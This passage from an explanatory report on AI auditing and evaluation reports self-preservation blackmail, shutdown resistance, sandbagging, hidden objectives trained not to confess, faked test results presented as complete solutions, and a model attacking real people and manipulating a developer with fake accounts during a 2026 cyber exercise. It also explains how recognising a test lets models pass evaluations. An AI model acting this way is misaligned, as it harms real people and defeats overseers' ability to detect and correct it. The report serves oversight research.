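- **A shared experiment.** Both sets of prompts, run in both test environments and scored in both ways, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the set-up.

One condition in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments came close to removing the conflict, because the models had no explicit goal and the system due to replace them had the same aims as they did. Most models still blackmailed an executive. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Suspicion also matters in the shutdown tests. In 89% of the non-compliant runs in DeepMind's 84% condition, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of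 the challenge.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects signs that it is being tested may behave better because of the test, just as a driver may slow down because an examiner is in the car. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive system able to recognise tests could appear harmless during them and act differently in use.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic examined whether the model acted on it by reading the model's activations during Anthropic's own automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness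 of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

Neither figure measures how much suspicion of being tested affects the verdict. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, testers will observe misbehaviour in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8%. If it suspected nothing in real use, the rate there would be 20%. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the same 96% would not distort the test result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect in Mythos 5.2.

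Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This is direct evidence that awareness of being tested can cause a model to pass. Apollo Research argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to run such experiments, because awareness may not appear in the model's written reasoning.

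An agent can also use the belief that it is in a simulation as an excuse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. If this belief had caused the attacks, the model should not have attacked when it recognised that the people were real. But it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The AISI researchers found similar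 results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Newer Claude models behaved better in these recreated tests, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Rerunning the tests with that awareness suppressed in the newer models would help to decide between these explanations. If the improvement disappeared, that would mean the models had passed largely because they recognised the test.

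## Do the methods find causes that are already known, and does inside access help?

Anthropic and AISI each investigated why Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during the July 2026 cybersecurity exercise. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic published its assessment alongside AISI's, but neither can be confirmed or refuted because nobody has an independent record of what in the model's training led to the attacks. Even full agreement would not have proved them correct, since both organisations could have made the same mistake.

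A *known-answer test* avoids this problem. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it. Researchers use the same approach when they plant faults in driving software or mistakes in agent transcripts, but here they plant a lasting tendency, which may appear in only some conversations.

### The auditing game of 2025

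In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The hidden objective was to give whatever answers the reward model would score highly, even where the scores were mistaken.

To plant it, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these errors, including some that appeared only in the documents. The researchers then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

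The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, examined features from a sparse autoencoder and used unusual prompts to get revealing responses from the model.

This suggests that inside access helps, but four teams are very few. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without inside access. The three successful teams also had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer. A second 2025 game used models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that outside access was not enough to identify those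 models either.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. They made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. One target flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

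Half of the targets were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. When told that they were PRISM-4, these models behaved as the documents described.

Many of the new models confessed as soon as someone asked. A model that was good at hiding something would not do this, so the researchers used an automated system to provoke confessions and trained the models to withhold them. The milder version of this training used rewritten answers that revealed nothing. The tougher version also penalised the original confessions and produced models that confessed less often.

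The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025. It could set the target's instructions and talk to it, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, or very roughly 19,000 words, it had to submit ten guesses. Another language model then judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 configurations had 896 runs, 16 for every target.

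Three of the extra tools work from outside by changing how the target receives text. With *prefilling*, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and the target has to continue. *User sampling* makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* removes the chat format and has the target continue raw text.

| Available to the investigator besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
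|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with the same help | 58.0% |
| Conversations already collected by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

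The three outside tools made no difference until a helper model used them systematically, and then they were the best tools in the study. However, allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer who received such a list from a successful run might have to rule out nine wrong answers to find the right one. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same investigator with a stricter rule. The final report must name the concrete preference, such as a fondness for owls, and gets no credit for saying only that the model seems biased.

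Every target in AuditBench had something to find, and the investigator was told to identify it. The success rates therefore do not measure how often such an investigator would report a problem in a harmless model, which matters a great deal to a developer who does not know whether a model has a problem.

### Where the inside tools helped

The study included five tools that use the target's activations. Two add a direction to the activations, one to encourage honesty and the other to encourage confession. The third is a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, shows which words the network would predict partway through its computation. The fifth is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

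| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change with inside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Documents | Tougher | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Tougher | 3.8 points worse |

Each row covers only 14 targets, so the small losses in the last two may be due to chance. The gain in the first row is an average across tools with very unequal scores. On those targets, the honesty tool scored 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. That is still below the 86.6% that text completion with a helper reached on the same models.

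The sparse autoencoder had its clearest success on a target that criticises proposals to regulate AI when someone brings up specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found this behaviour in one run out of 16. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. The count rose to 14 with activation oracles and 15 with two of the assisted outside tools. This target was one of 12 on which the researchers had refined their tools, so the tools might do less well on an unfamiliar model.

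No inside tool helped with the model that was always positive towards Anthropic researchers, but user sampling with a helper did, in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. In user sampling, the target writes the user's messages, and here it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff from different AI companies.

The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from conversations and had received the tougher training against confession. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded on them in only 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested an auditing tool only on the easy targets could greatly overestimate how well it works.

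### Good evidence that led nowhere

Sheshadri and colleagues checked each tool's output separately from the investigator's conclusions. They found that a tool could supply good evidence without improving those conclusions, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

This is partly because the investigator used its tools poorly. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, even though the purpose of prefilling is to force an unusual one.

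Evidence could also displace more useful work. Petri's conversations helped the investigator identify the model that gives in to users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But its successes with the model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. The honesty tool also distracted investigators, by making targets admit to faults they did not have.

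At other times the investigator had the right clue but could not turn it into the right hypothesis. One target writes the expected test results directly into its code when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the answer, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a target growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator misread this as sycophancy.

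A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, might make these mistakes less often. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. But according to the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later work found that activation oracles and similar tools still gave investigating agents no clear gains. The most useful replication would run a current model on the same 56 targets with the same tools.

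*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors of coding agents different resources, including a codebase, and found that the resources could change how much bad behaviour the auditors drew out. An audit may therefore fail because of the resources the auditor was given as well as its tools.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The team restricted to messages was the only one to fail in the 2025 game, but the best tools in AuditBench worked through messages. These results are compatible because "inside access" covered different things in the two studies.

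The successful human teams could search the training data, which no AuditBench configuration allowed. If researchers plant an objective by training a model on documents that describe it, someone who can read those documents can find the objective much more easily than someone looking at activations. AuditBench's outside tools may also have worked partly by recovering the training data. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, which resemble the raw text this tool elicits, and user sampling reproduced the Anthropic employees from the training conversations. If so, both studies suggest that knowing what a model learned from is more useful than seeing its activations.

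The investigators also differed. A human team can notice that a clue doesn't fit its theory and start again, but Haiku 4.5 often failed to do so. AuditBench measured how much activations helped one fairly weak agent, so its results don't show how much they could help a skilled person.

Both studies may also make inside tools look better than they would on an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a network, whereas a tendency that developed gradually from a vast amount of data could be spread more widely. This problem also affects outside tools, because such a tendency may not come from a small set of documents that text completion could recover. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

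### Finding a tendency is not explaining an act

AuditBench tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour, but not whether it can identify the cause. Researchers planted each behaviour through conversations in some targets and documents in others, but an investigator that answered "flatters users" got full marks either way. The 2025 objective was closer to an explanation, because the aim of scoring well with the reward model accounts for the chocolate and many other oddities.

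An investigator who correctly identifies a model's habit can still be wrong to blame it for a particular run. Suppose a model with a planted habit of faking test results fakes them in 90 of 100 runs of some task, and the original model, without the habit, fakes them in 30. The planted training then made the difference in at least 60 of the 90 runs, or two thirds. Up to 30 might have gone wrong without it, perhaps because the instructions were ambiguous.

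To do better, the investigator needs a counterfactual re-run. *Would this change your answer?* tests explanations of natural behaviour this way, by checking whether the change that an explanation predicts occurs. Such a test can refute an explanation even when the true cause is unknown, but a correct prediction doesn't rule out other explanations that predict the same change.

### How much should auditors see?

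Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients can search for failures more effectively, and can train the model further to expose abilities it does not normally show. They also wanted auditors to see information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its data and internal evaluations.

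AuditBench's results support that paper's title more than they support the usefulness of activations. Auditors using ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour in almost two thirds of runs, so an audit limited to a chat window would be weak. Control over the format of the prompt helped most. It still counts as black-box testing, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it. Anyone negotiating access for an auditor should ask for that control and for information about the training data, as well as for the model's internals.

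Developers object that inside access creates risks. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. Stolen weights would be worse than a leaked document, since the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. To address such concerns, Casper and colleagues proposed that auditors work through secure interfaces or on the developer's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality.

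Defence buyers face a similar obstacle when suppliers treat their software as proprietary. A ministry can make access a condition of purchase, but an outside evaluator of a commercial AI model usually depends on the developer's consent. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute (AISI). AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

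### What evaluators received in 2026

The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how much the terms of access can vary within a year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. For the report, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited chains of thought and other non-public information.

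Evaluators can also find weaknesses in a company's argument without testing a model. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied redacted passages and internal reviews and answered more than two dozen questions. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

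The next test of this kind concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers don't want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases one supporting argument on the company's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, but concludes from this only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

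In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A demanding known-answer test could address this doubt by measuring how often the company's own auditors find a dangerous tendency that someone else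 has planted.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still had to rely on the company's account of its own tests, because the arrangement did not give them access to the underlying evidence.

Anthropic announced broader access terms on 15 October, too late for that review. A METR team now has what Anthropic calls employee-like access, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which it takes to mean holding no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

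The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose when redactions affected its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen it were unsure what it meant.

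Deeper access for evaluators therefore leaves everyone else relying on the evaluators' judgement. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not prevent confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
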